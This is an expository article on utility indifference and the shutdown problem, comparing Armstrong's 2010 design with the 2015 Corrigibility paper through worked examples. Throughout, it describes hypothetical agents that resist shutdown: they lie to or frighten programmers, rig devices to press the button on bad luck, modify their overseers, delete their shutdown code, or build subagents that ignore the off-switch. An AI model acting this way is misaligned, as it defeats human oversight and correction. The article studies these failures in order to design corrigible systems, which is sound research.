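# Utility indifference and the objection that agents act as if shutdown is impossible

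## What was utility indifference meant to do, and how does it work?

Utility indifference is a proposed way to give an advanced AI an off-switch that it has no reason to resist. It adjusts the agent's utility function, the rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that the agent expects equal value whether or not a chosen event, such as its own shutdown, occurs. Armstrong (2010) set out the first version in *Utility indifference*, a five-page report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Five years later, Armstrong co-wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which made the main objection to the idea. *Corrigibility* showed that an agent of this kind acts as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button, and so takes bets that look absurd to anyone who knows the button might be pressed. The two papers describe slightly different agents, and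 much of the later argument depends on the difference.

### The shutdown problem

An expected-utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by that outcome's probability, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the largest total. The procedure gives survival no value of its own, but it can still give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the utility function counts paperclips, and the agent knows it will make no more of them after a shutdown. Lowering the chance of shutdown then raises the expected number of paperclips, so the agent will do it unless doing so would lose more expected paperclips than it gains.

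Adding a shutdown routine to the code does not help for long if the agent can edit that code. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that an agent still maximising paperclips would delete the routine, because shutting down would mean fewer paperclips. The programmers have to change what the agent maximises, so that it prefers to shut down once the shutdown button is pressed.

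How many goals would lead an agent to resist shutdown is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several final goals, including respect for human wishes, and that self-preservation can serve one of them while damaging the set as a whole. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is about to go badly wrong, which gives an agent that cares about such outcomes a reason to comply. These points count against the claim that nearly every capable agent would resist shutdown, but less against Armstrong's project, which starts from an AI whose makers do not fully understand its motives and so cannot trust that they include respect for human wishes.

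Soares and colleagues reduce the situation to three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, which tells it what they did. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down. The chance of a press can depend on a1, so the model can represent manipulation, such as jamming the button or lying to the programmers, as a first action that changes this chance. The agent picks a2 to maximise its utility given a1 and o. It picks a1 to maximise expected utility, foreseeing how it will choose a2.

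The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is a first attempt at stating what they want done, and may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. They must combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent reason to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
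3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself, or to bring a press about in some other way.
4. U gives it reason to build successors and subagents (new or modified agents, or controlling software) only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

*Corrigibility* calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. The paper uses the button as a small model of that aim, with no plan to fit one to a real machine. It also takes U_S as given, which it admits is unrealistic, because an agent halfway through putting up a building cannot simply let go of the heavy machinery. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still measures its own proposal against the desiderata in *Corrigibility*.

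### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

The obvious combination uses U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is, where U_S assigns a fixed utility c to shutting down and a lower utility to anything else. This meets the first desideratum, because shutting down is the action with the highest utility after a press. The difficulty is deciding how large c should be.

Take an agent that expects 10 from normal work if the programmers leave the button alone, and suppose the chance of a press is one half. By lying to the programmers it can cut that chance to 10%. By alarming them it can raise the chance to 90%. Either trick costs it 1 unit of U_N, which it feels only if no press comes, since after a press it collects c and nothing else. The expected utilities are then:

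| Reward for shutdown, c | Leave the button alone | Lie to prevent a press | Raise alarm to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With c at 0, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 5, while lying gives a 90% chance of 9, or 8.1, so the agent lies. With c at 20, it would rather frighten its programmers into turning it off. Theorem 1 of *Corrigibility* generalizes the first case. For any action that makes a press less likely at some loss of utility, there is a threshold for c below which the agent prefers that action to honest work. Theorem 2 generalizes the second case, with a threshold above which the agent accepts a loss of utility to make a press more likely. In the example, the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25.

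Soares and colleagues regard the second failure as potentially very dangerous. Programmers press the shutdown button when the agent misbehaves, so an agent that wants the reward and cannot reach the button itself has a reason to do deliberate harm until somebody presses it.

When c is between the two thresholds, neither trick benefits the agent. This safe range narrows as the penalty for manipulation falls. If the penalty for lying and for raising the alarm is 0.1 instead of 1, c must be between 9.775 and 10.025. With no penalty, c must equal 10, the agent's expected utility from normal work.

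Later results suggest that the problem extends beyond the three-step model. Thornley proves related theorems for a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers, and finds that more patient agents will give up more now to influence whether the button is pressed later. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the 2015 results to settings where the agent only partly observes the world, and concludes that no single reward function can meet all five desiderata across a whole class of such problems. However, its agents can also take an action that replaces all their future rewards with a larger constant, an option absent from the button model.

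The programmers cannot in general just set c to 10, because they do not know beforehand what the agent can achieve under U_N. Even if they guessed correctly, c, the compensation for shutdown, would have to change whenever the agent's prospects under U_N changed. If the agent wins a lottery and those prospects rise from 10 to 100 while c stays at 10, leaving the button alone is worth 55 and lying is worth 90.1, so an agent that was safe before now has a strong reason to resist shutdown. If its prospects fall to 2 instead, leaving the button alone is worth 6 and provoking a press is worth 9.1.

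### Armstrong's random event

Armstrong opens his 2010 report with a person in a room, finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. An ordinary AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before revealing its intentions.

His forum post of the same period, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, adds probabilities to the story. An open bid for power fails 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the explosives. A bid that also neutralises the observer fails 2% of the time, because more can go wrong with a more complicated plan. An ordinary AI accepts the extra risk because otherwise the explosives will almost certainly destroy it. An AI that values an explosion exactly as much as a successful takeover gains nothing from the extra risk, so it leaves the observer alone and the explosives can destroy it.

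But nobody knows how much the AI would value a takeover. Armstrong remarks that if its makers knew, they would just set that value to zero or minus infinity. He instead puts a random event, X, between the button and the explosives. Pressing the button triggers a quantum measurement. If X = 1, which is nearly certain, the explosives go off. If X = 0, the signal fails and they do not go off, which is the blocking event. The makers can then make the AI value X = 1 and X = 0 equally without understanding anything else about what it values.

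Comparing overall averages is not enough to make the AI indifferent, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out to Armstrong. For example, there might be two equally likely histories leading up to X. If the event blocks the signal, the first history is worth 2 to the AI and the second 0. If the explosives go off, both are worth 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so adding 1 to the value of each explosion makes them equal. But if the AI then learns that it is in the first history, survival is worth 2 and an explosion only 1, so it again has a reason to meddle.

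Armstrong therefore makes the correction separately for each history. Let E be the set of all worlds that share one history up to X, E1 the worlds in that set where X = 1, and E0 those where X = 0. Write U(E1) and U(E0) for the expected utility within each part, and u for the AI's original utility function, which plays the role of U_N. The new function, v, equals u everywhere except in worlds where X = 1. There,

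v = u - U(E1) + U(E0).

The average of u over E1 is U(E1), so the first two terms cancel on average and leave U(E0). Both outcomes of X now have the same expected value. In Bostrom's example, the correction adds 2 to the explosion in the first history and nothing to the explosion in the second, so it no longer matters which history the AI finds itself in. Nothing the AI can observe before X distinguishes E1 from E0, so no observation can make the two expected values differ. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X are the same whatever the probability that X = 1, so its makers can make that probability as close to 1 as they like.

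They should stop short of certainty. If the AI could work out that X = 0 was impossible, U(E0) would be an average over worlds with zero probability, and the calculation would divide zero by zero. A quantum measurement avoids this and also keeps the probability constant, as Armstrong wanted. The event is also easy to specify. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes a version in which an off-button's signal runs along a wire, and a random event on the wire lets the signal through or stops it. That event is far simpler to define than "the button will never be pushed".

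One commenter on the forum post proposed making the AI believe that the signal will fail, by setting the prior probability of every X = 1 world to zero and scaling up the rest. Armstrong replied that this would have the same effect but would make the AI believe impossible things. A superintelligence might deduce that humans had tampered with its beliefs, and why. It would still prefer X = 0 to X = 1, so it might try to repair those beliefs. And if the event didn't destroy the AI, it would afterwards find that something it had thought impossible had just happened. Changing the utility function instead leaves the AI's beliefs accurate. But the AI still acts as if it believed the signal will fail, and the problem of bad gambles arises because it also bets that way.

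### The 2015 version

In the detonator story the AI does not have to cooperate in its own destruction. The explosives see to that. Soares and colleagues want an agent that carries out its own shutdown, safely, and so they need U_S as well as U_N. They also drop the random event. Their combined function is

U = U_N(a1, o, a2) if there is no press,

U = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if there is a press,

and the correction term f is

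f(a1) = E(U_N | no press; a1) - E(U_S | press; a1),

where E(U_N | no press; a1) means the utility the agent expects under U_N, given that it has taken action a1 and no press follows. The first half of f is a bonus. It pays the agent for everything it would have expected had the programmers left the button alone, and so removes the motive to prevent a press. The second half is a penalty, which takes away whatever the agent expects to earn under U_S, and with it the motive to cause one.

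Suppose that after some first action the agent expects a utility of 10 if the button is not pressed, and 1 under U_S if it is. Then f adds 9 to the second case, so both are worth 10. If the first action wins the agent a lottery and the 10 becomes 100, f becomes 99 and the two cases are still equal. The compensation changes with the agent's prospects, which a fixed c could not do. With more than three steps, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

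Theorem 3 establishes that such an agent shuts down when the button is pressed. By the time it sees the press, it has already taken a1, so f(a1) is a fixed number, the same for every second action still available. If f(a1) is 9 and U_S gives 1 for a safe shutdown and 0 for carrying on, U gives 10 and 9. Adding a constant to every option doesn't change their order, so the agent chooses as a pure U_S-maximiser would. For the same reason, the definition of U isn't circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. One can work out the second action from U_S alone and then calculate f. U therefore satisfies the first desideratum. It doesn't satisfy the fourth, because an agent that expects equal value whether or not the button is pressed has no reason to use resources to keep its off-switch working.

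Accounts of utility indifference often run the two constructions together. Arbital credits Armstrong's 2010 report with an offset between the normal and the shutdown utility functions, and leaves the random event out. *Forum digest* (2015), a summary of the discussion among researchers that March, is more careful and notes that *Corrigibility* does not exactly reflect Armstrong's approach. His original equalises two outcomes of a random event that comes after the press. The 2015 version equalises the press and its absence. Armstrong kept the random event when he extended his method to changes of utility function. In the notation used here, his agent receives, once the signal gets through,

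U_S - E(U_S | signal gets through) + E(U_N | signal blocked).

The penalty is much the same as in f. The bonus comes from a different set of worlds.

Suppose a project has an even chance of going well or badly. If it goes well, the programmers leave the button alone and the result is worth 10. If it goes badly, they press the button, though the result would be worth 2 if the agent carried on. The 2015 version calculates the bonus from the worlds without a press, which are all good, so the agent counts a press as worth 10 and values the whole prospect at 10. Armstrong's version calculates the bonus from worlds where the programmers pressed the button but the signal failed. The project has gone just as badly in those worlds, so the agent counts a press as worth 2 and values the prospect at 6. The first agent leaves the bad outcomes out of its valuation, so it can gain by making presses coincide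 with bad luck. The second agent still counts bad outcomes in full, provided it cannot influence the random event, but it plans as if the signal will always fail.

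## Why does an indifferent agent act as if the button will never be pressed, and what bets follow?

The correction term f makes a press worth exactly as much to the agent as no press, and the bad bets follow from that equality in a few lines of algebra. In the 2015 version, suppose that after a first action a1 the programmers press the button with probability p. If they leave it alone, U is simply U_N, and the agent expects

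E(U_N | no press; a1).

If they press it, the agent expects what it will earn under U_S, plus f(a1):

E(U_S | press; a1) + E(U_N | no press; a1) - E(U_S | press; a1) = E(U_N | no press; a1).

The two U_S terms cancel and leave the same quantity as before. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

E(U; a1) = (1 - p) E(U_N | no press; a1) + p E(U_N | no press; a1) = E(U_N | no press; a1).

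Because the probability of a press has dropped out, the agent prefers whichever of two first actions has the higher E(U_N | no press) (Theorem 4 of *Corrigibility*). In the earlier example, working honestly and leaving the button alone is now worth 10, and lying or raising the alarm is worth 9, however much either trick changes the chance of a press. The agent would stay honest even if a trick lowered the value by only a thousandth of a unit.

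Theorem 5 restates the equation as a description of behaviour. An agent that maximised U_N and was certain the button would not be pressed would rank its first actions by the same number as the indifferent agent, so the two make the same first choice. If the button is not pressed, they also make the same second choice.

This alone is enough to make the agent accept a bad bet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the button will be pressed, and the agent is offered a bet that gains it 1 unit if there is no press and loses it 1,000 units if there is. The bet loses 499.5 units on average, but the agent values it at plus 1 because the formula leaves out its losses after a press.

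### The coin and the arm

The agent can also make a second kind of bad bet, because it can influence in which worlds the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss where, under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth nothing. The agent can watch the coin, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, heads and tails are equally likely among the worlds without a press, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button is pressed in every tails world. The coin landed heads in all the worlds without a press, so building is worth 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would do so even if that lowered its payoff by 4 units, since 6 is still more than 5.

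The coin remains fair. The extra value comes from the correction term, which gives the agent, after a press, the utility it would have expected without one. With the arm in place, that utility is 10, so the agent gets 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

This is consistent with Theorem 4, under which the agent will not accept a loss to change the chance of a press. The theorem measures loss by E(U_N | no press), and the arm raises that value by 5. The theorem therefore protects against manipulation that makes the unpressed worlds worse, but not against manipulation that improves them by moving the bad outcomes into worlds where the button is pressed.

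An indifferent agent could buy a lottery ticket, build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins, and value the plan as if winning were certain, however low the odds. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that the programmers press the button for it.

The agent can also have an incentive to prevent a press. If an arm exists that presses the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove it, because with that arm in place the unpressed worlds are all tails. Soares and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which the programmers would shut the agent down on seeing something that U_N, which may be mistaken, counts as very good news. The agent then has an incentive to modify the programmers so that they no longer react this way. The second and third desiderata, which forbid incentives to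 prevent or cause a press, therefore both fail, even though Theorem 4 seemed to guarantee them.

The agent has to make these arrangements in advance. When the model has more than three steps, f is recalculated for each partial history, so an agent that has already seen tails expects 0 with or without a press and gains nothing by pressing. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online resources for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an agent that terrifies its user whenever it suffers a setback. This puts the objection a little loosely, because such an agent gains only if it committed to that policy before it knew whether the setback would occur.

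Soares and colleagues call this behaviour managing the news, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it in 1981 against evidential decision theory. That theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them, even when the action does not cause the good outcome. The indifferent agent similarly acts as if committing to press the button after bad luck would prevent the bad luck.

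The resemblance is only partial, however. An evidential decision theorist who simply maximised U_N would have no use for the arm, because learning that it had built one would leave the chance of heads at one half. Heads becomes certain only if the button also stays unpressed, and the utility function U makes the agent evaluate everything on that assumption. Changing how the agent treats its own actions as evidence would therefore not fix the fault unless it also changed the conditional expectation inside f. A repair by counterfactual reasoning would have to change that expectation.

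### The lottery objection of 2010

A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* raised the lottery version of this objection against Armstrong's original design in 2010, before *Corrigibility* was published. The commenter imagined having been made indifferent to dying the next day, and considered a lottery with a 99% chance of losing 1 unit and a 1% chance of winning 99. Played normally, the lottery is worth 0.01 × 99 - 0.99 × 1 = 0, the same as not playing. If the player also commits to dying after a loss, they survive only by winning, so survival is worth 99. If indifference makes death worth as much as survival, the whole plan is worth 99.

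Other readers thought this had to be a mistake. One replied that an agent indifferent to dying gets the same utility from losing and dying as from losing and living, so it could never gain by killing itself. The critic answered that surviving and winning could be made to happen in almost exactly the same worlds, so that indifference between death and survival would amount to indifference between death and winning. The critic also saw that the player would have to commit before losing, since a player who has already lost has no further reason to die.

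The critic then restated the plan in Armstrong's formalism. The player builds an agent and instructs it to enter a lottery drawn at 11 p.m. If the ticket loses, the agent tries to kill the player. If the ticket wins, the winnings arrive at 1 a.m. Meanwhile the player sees and hears nothing, and learns at midnight whether the agent has made an attempt. The forum post had grouped together worlds that the AI could not tell apart before the random event, and a player who sees and hears nothing cannot tell winning from losing.

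Armstrong replied that the critic had equalised the wrong pair of outcomes. His AI is indifferent only between the two results of one quantum measurement, X, which takes place after somebody has triggered the detonator, rather than between dying and surviving in general. An AI that loses the lottery can trigger the detonator, and X then either sets off the explosives or blocks the signal, but the AI has lost the lottery in both cases. The correction in Armstrong's report compares only worlds that share the same history up to X, so it excludes a world where the ticket won and nobody touched the detonator.

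With the critic's numbers, an explosion and survival after a losing ticket are both worth -1. The plan's expected value is therefore 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (-1) = 0, no better than staying at home. Armstrong allowed exceptions for an AI that could manipulate quantum events and for an outsider who offered the AI a reward to stop being indifferent. The critic conceded, attributing part of the confusion to the post's definition of indistinguishable worlds and most of it to careless reading.

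The concession was right about the 2010 design. But the 2015 version makes the comparison the critic had in mind, and in that version the lottery plan is worth 99.

### The bet that remains in Armstrong's version

Armstrong's design escapes the lottery trick, but Soares and colleagues remark that it still leads agents to act as if they had incorrect beliefs, and so to take bad gambles. The same algebra shows which ones. Put his random event into the three-step model, so that the agent switches to U_S only if the programmers press the button and the signal gets through. After a press, the agent expects E(U_N | press, signal blocked; a1) whether or not the signal is blocked. The value of a first action is therefore

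(1 - p) E(U_N | no press; a1) + p E(U_N | press, signal blocked; a1).

This time p stays in the formula, so the agent gives a press its true probability and weights wrongly only what happens to the signal afterwards. Because the blocking event is independent of the coin, tails still comes up in half of the worlds where the signal is blocked. With the arm, the agent gets 0.5 × 10 from heads and 0.5 × 0 from tails, which is 5, the same as it gets from watching.

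The blocking event must be independent of the agent's actions. If the agent could influence it, the agent might ensure that the button is pressed and then rig the wire to let the signal through unless it won the lottery. It would then have won in every world where the signal is blocked, and the trick would work again.

Even when the agent has no such influence, it bets on the blocking event at wildly wrong odds. Suppose the signal has a 10^-100 chance of being blocked. The agent promises a businessperson that it will have its own button pressed. If the signal gets through, the businessperson receives everything the agent owns. If it is blocked, the agent receives ten times as much. This is a near-certain profit for the businessperson. The agent ignores the case in which the signal gets through, so it values the deal at ten times its assets and loses everything. The deal also gives the agent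 a reason to cause a press, because it treats the blocked signal as certain only after a press.

The table compares these gambles. The second column gives their expected U_N at the true odds, assuming shutdown itself adds nothing. In the last row, the agent stakes 1 unit to win 10.

| Plan | True odds | 2015 version | Armstrong's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm that presses on tails | 5 | 10 | 5 |
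| Play the lottery and die on losing | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Win 1 if no press, lose 1,000 if pressed | -499.5 | 1 | -499.5 |
| Cause a press and bet on a blocked signal | almost -1 | no such event | 10 |

The remaining fault appears even when nobody offers the agent a bet. In the 2015 paper that extends his method to changes of utility function, Armstrong considers an agent that can do some good by its present values now, or more good later. The agent knows that its makers will have changed its values by then, so it will no longer want to do the later act. He proves that it still waits whenever the later gain is larger. If it can gain 10 now or 11 later, it passes up the 10 and then never does the act that would gain the 11. Armstrong wanted this result because it shows that the agent does not scheme around the coming change, but it also means that the agent cannot prepare for the change.

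### How far does "as if" go?

Armstrong accepted this description. In 2010 a commenter said that the modified AI would essentially act as if it were certain the measurement would come out 0, and he answered "Yes." In 2015 he explained that the AI behaves much like one with an unmodified utility function that believes the signal cannot get through. He added that the reverse adjustment, changing the value of a blocked signal to match that of a successful one, would make the AI act as if shutdown always worked.

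The forum post *Utility vs Probability* explains why a change in values can imitate a change in beliefs. Suppose an action gains 3 units if some event happens and loses 4 if it does not, and the chances are even. The action is worth -0.5, so the agent declines. If the agent doubled its odds on the event, the probability would rise to 2/3 and the action would be worth 2/3, so the agent would accept. It would also accept if it kept the even odds but doubled the utility at stake in worlds where the event happens, because the action would then be worth 0.5 × 6 - 0.5 × 4 = 1. The two changes always lead to the same choice, as long as the agent cannot affect the event. Indifference is the extreme case, in which the utility at stake is multiplied by zero.

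Commenters then asked why changing the agent's values would be safer than giving it false beliefs, and asked for one example where the two methods led to different behaviour. The post's author first admitted that changing values had just felt safer, because all the false-belief proposals he had heard seemed to fail. He later added that changing one probability requires adjusting every probability connected with it, whereas a change in utility is automatically consistent. A commenter replied that raising the probability of each world in which the event happens would also keep the probabilities consistent.

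The following year, Armstrong (2016) distinguished false beliefs from preferences in the discussion of *JFK was not assassinated*, a post about an agent with a prior probability of zero that anyone ever shot President Kennedy. He pointed out that an agent with a prior of 2/3 for heads on a fair coin will move towards 1/2 as it studies the coin. But an agent that gets double the reward for heads will go on betting as if the chance were 2/3, however much it learns, because evidence doesn't change its preference. Armstrong held that a false belief and a preference have the same effect only at zero, where evidence can't correct the belief either. An indifferent agent acts as if the probability of a press were zero, so before a press it behaves much like an agent that falsely believes the button will never be pressed.

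An indifferent agent and an agent that believes a press is impossible behave differently once the button is pressed. The agent in Armstrong's story first dismisses the films of the assassination as fakes and the witnesses as deluded. Later it infers an extraordinarily thorough conspiracy, and finally an undetectable miracle. An agent that believed its button could not be pressed might explain away a press in a similar way, perhaps as a sensor fault, and keep working. The indifferent 2015 agent sees the press, accepts it and shuts down, as Theorem 3 established.

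Cruder ways of changing an agent's values lack this advantage. In the same discussion, Armstrong described an Oracle, an AI confined to answering questions, that cares only about worlds in which a random event erases its answer before anyone reads it. A commenter called gjm argued that once such an Oracle saw signs that people had read the answer, it would act as if some mysterious process had leaked it. Armstrong agreed, and said that one would switch the Oracle off before that point or change its motivations. Unlike the 2015 agent, which has U_S to work for, the Oracle has no goal in the worlds it has stopped caring about, so it keeps acting on the remote chance that it is in a world it still cares about.

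*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* therefore goes too far when it says that the indifferent agent has an "injured belief system" that makes it think setbacks cannot happen. The agent needs accurate beliefs to misbehave as it does. It builds the arm because it knows that tails is possible, and it can design an attractive bet only if it knows how unlikely a blocked signal is. Asking the agent what it believes cannot settle the matter, though, because, as gjm observed, its answers are also actions chosen to maximise its utility. It may say that the event will happen, just as it plans for the event to happen.

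The agent also acts as if it held a false belief about only one safeguard, the one it is indifferent to. The commenter who first described the 2010 design in these terms doubted that Armstrong's AI would be careless enough to reveal its intentions. It would disregard the explosives, but the observer might still telephone the power plant or have another button, and the AI would take those possibilities as seriously as any other agent would. It might keep looking cooperative until it could survive every remaining countermeasure. Armstrong granted that the explosives might make little difference to the outcome, but hoped that an AI that neutralised the other safeguards first would at least give people time.

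## Why would an indifferent agent not preserve or repair its off-switch?

An off-switch is useful only while everything the agent controls still responds to it, and the correction term f gives the agent no reason to maintain that. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a construction project in which the agent writes the software that runs the heavy machinery. It can make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, or it can leave that feature out and save a little time.

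Suppose that under plan A the agent leaves the feature out. The project is then worth 100 under U_N if no one presses the off-switch. If someone does press it, the machines keep running with nobody in charge, which is worth -1,000,000 under U_S. Under plan B the agent spends the extra time to include the feature. The project is then worth 99.99 under U_N if no one presses the off-switch, and pressing it leads to a safe halt, which is worth 0 under U_S.

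| | Plan A: machines ignore the button | Plan B: machines obey the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N expected without a press | 100 | 99.99 |
| U_S expected after a press | -1,000,000 | 0 |
| Correction term f | 1,000,100 | 99.99 |
| Total after a press, U_S + f | 100 | 99.99 |

The agent chooses plan A. Since f is the first row minus the second, it fully compensates the agent for the million-unit disaster, so the only remaining difference between the plans is the hundredth of a unit that A saves. Theorem 6 of *Corrigibility*, which follows directly from Theorem 4, states that, in general, no loss under U_S, however large, outweighs even the smallest gain in E(U_N | no press). Increasing the penalty for runaway machines in U_S doesn't help, because f rises by the same amount. An agent with the same U_N and U_S but no f would choose B once the chance of a press exceeded about one in a hundred million.

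Theorem 3 still holds, so the agent has an incentive to stop the machines once the button is pressed. But by then it has already written the software, and it may no longer be able to stop them.

### Neglect and sabotage

The machinery software is an example of a subagent that ignores the button. The agent builds whatever does the job with the fewest resources, so it can produce such a subagent without aiming to. A shutdown feature usually takes some time, computing power or testing, but the agent might include one that had another use, such as a halting routine that also prevented collisions. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) accordingly limits its criticism to a shutdown apparatus that is "only used during shutdown".

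The button itself can also decay, or the agent may find a better use for its parts. *Corrigibility* requires that a corrigible agent tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers that it is broken. Armstrong accepted in 2015 that his AI has no motive to protect the button's setup and may dismantle it for raw materials.

An agent can lack a motive to protect its off-switch without having a motive to destroy it. In the first section's example, an agent with no reward for shutdown would give up as much as 5 of its 10 units to make sure nobody could press the button. A truly indifferent agent would give up nothing to disable the button or to repair it. The forum post *Learning values versus indifference* similarly describes an AI whose makers can update its values as having no incentive to manipulate the updating process, "but also no incentive to preserve it".

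The 2015 version is not always neutral about the button, because its agent manages the news. In the earlier project, which was equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, the programmers pressed the button only if things went badly, and the agent valued the project at 10. If the wire breaks, no press reaches the agent, the bad worlds count again, and the value falls to 6, so the agent would give up as much as 4 units to repair the wire. If the programmers instead press the button when they see what U_N counts as the good outcome, the agent values the project at 2 with a working button and 6 with a broken one, so it would give up as much as 4 units to break the button. Armstrong's version is neutral because it values the project at 6 in all these cases.

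### The minus sign in the correction term

The agent may also delete its own shutdown code. Arbital sets the goal that the AI should approve of keeping this code and write some if it finds none. Combining U_N and U_S without f achieves this, because an agent that cares about U_S after the button is pressed wants to be able to shut down. Adding f removes that incentive, according to an argument that Arbital credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who both co-wrote *Corrigibility*. The problem is that f contains U_S with a minus sign, and Arbital's rule of thumb is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

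The argument concerns an agent that makes a series of choices, with f recalculated as it goes. If the agent judges the future by the current value of f, it will disapprove of later versions of itself that use a different value, and an agent that can edit its own code may act on that disapproval. If it allows for the later recalculations, any plan that makes a shutdown go worse also raises the compensation, so the agent behaves as though U_N were its whole utility function. Deleting the shutdown code would be disastrous if someone pressed the button, but f would rise enough to offset the loss.

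Arbital's argument shows only that a self-modifying AI has no reason to keep its shutdown function, because U_S appears once with a plus sign and once, as an average, with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Arbital's conclusion that the AI will not keep the function also requires assuming that keeping the code uses some resources, if only memory and the work of copying it into each new version. That is a modest assumption for an agent that often rewrites itself.

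A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* (Armstrong, 2014) raised the point about memory, imagining an AI that replaces its utility function with something more compressible to reuse the space. Armstrong answered that the AI would accept only the kind of change its makers had specified and would defend its overall utility function against all others, as any maximiser does. This is a good answer to the commenter's other worries, about accidents and saboteurs, since an AI with scrambled goals would achieve less of what it now values. But it doesn't give the AI a reason to keep the shutdown code, because a successor that drops U_S and keeps U_N scores just as well on the overall function and needs less memory.

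In his 2010 report, Armstrong treated his correction as a filter on the utility function, one that changes nothing when applied a second time. He thought it evident that a self-improving AI would replace one filtered function with another unless it had some special reason not to, such as another agent's vow to blow up every AI with the filter. But he warned that the AI might keep the filter and still defeat its purpose, for instance by placing a higher value on defecting in worlds where the random event never takes place. He suggested coding the filter centrally, where people could easily verify it, so that the AI would find it hard to drop the filter without being noticed.

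His expectation is more reasonable for the detonator story than for the 2015 agent. In the story, the explosives go off regardless of the AI's code. A successor without the filter would guard against them again, and the filtered AI would count the extra risk of failure as a loss, so it has a small reason to stay indifferent. The 2015 agent has to carry out its own shutdown. Once it deletes the code for doing so, the button is no longer a threat, and its successor wastes no effort guarding against a press.

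### Whether Armstrong's version avoids the failure

After presenting Theorem 6, Soares and colleagues remark that Armstrong's version of indifference "averts this particular failure mode", but the formula Armstrong published the same year does not avert it. With plan A, once the signal gets through, the agent receives -1,000,000 under U_S, has its expected -1,000,000 subtracted, and gains the 100 it would have expected under U_N had something blocked the signal, for a total of 100. Plan B comes to 99.99, so this agent also chooses the machines that ignore the button. The random event makes no difference here because the formula still subtracts U_S.

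Armstrong proves the general point himself. His Lemma 4.3 shows that an agent about to switch to a new utility function is indifferent among actions that affect only how well the new function will be satisfied. In a footnote to the same paper, he concedes that the agent might not be motivated to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and could create subagents without it, though he adds that a small tweak might resolve the problem. *Corrigibility* cites this paper as forthcoming, so its remark may describe an earlier draft, but the footnote is the better guide to the published design.

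He also defended the neglect as part of the method. An indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but he allowed that it might still be undesirable.

Indifference requires the subtraction in f, as we can see by removing it and leaving only the bonus. After a press, plan A would then be worth 100 - 1,000,000 and plan B 99.99, so the agent would build the obedient machines. But suppose that even obedient machines do some damage as they halt, which U_S puts at -5. A press is now worth 94.99 and no press 99.99, so the agent has a reason to prevent the press. Under a formula of this kind, an agent that cares how a shutdown goes will also care whether one happens.

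*Learning values versus indifference* finds a similar trade-off in an AI that is uncertain about its values and learns them by asking people. Such an AI protects the learning process, because better information about its values improves its choices on average. But it also tries to steer the answers towards whichever values are easier to satisfy. The post describes an unsuccessful attempt to design a compensatory reward that would remove the motive to steer the answers while keeping the motive to protect the learning process.

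Armstrong concluded that indifference "must be combined with more active measures", though he still thought it very valuable that the AI would have no motive to remove a key vulnerability. In 2014 he had proposed a separate, adjustable module for any positive desire the AI had to improve its values. The 2015 paper grants that adding such a preference would upset the balance, but argues that designers could calculate the effect precisely. Armstrong did not say what the active measures for a shutdown button would be. People could inspect and repair the button themselves, and an indifferent agent would have no motive to stop them as long as the repairs didn't interfere with its work. That might be enough for a button on a wall, but inspecting and repairing all the software that a capable agent writes would be much harder.

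### How much should an agent pay to stay stoppable?

Soares and colleagues thought this failure harder to fix than the bad gambles, because indifference depends on compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. They also saw a conflict between two of their desiderata. The fifth, on maximising U_N, favours plan A, while the fourth, on successors and subagents, requires plan B. An agent can satisfy both only if someone decides how much U_N it should give up to keep shutdown possible.

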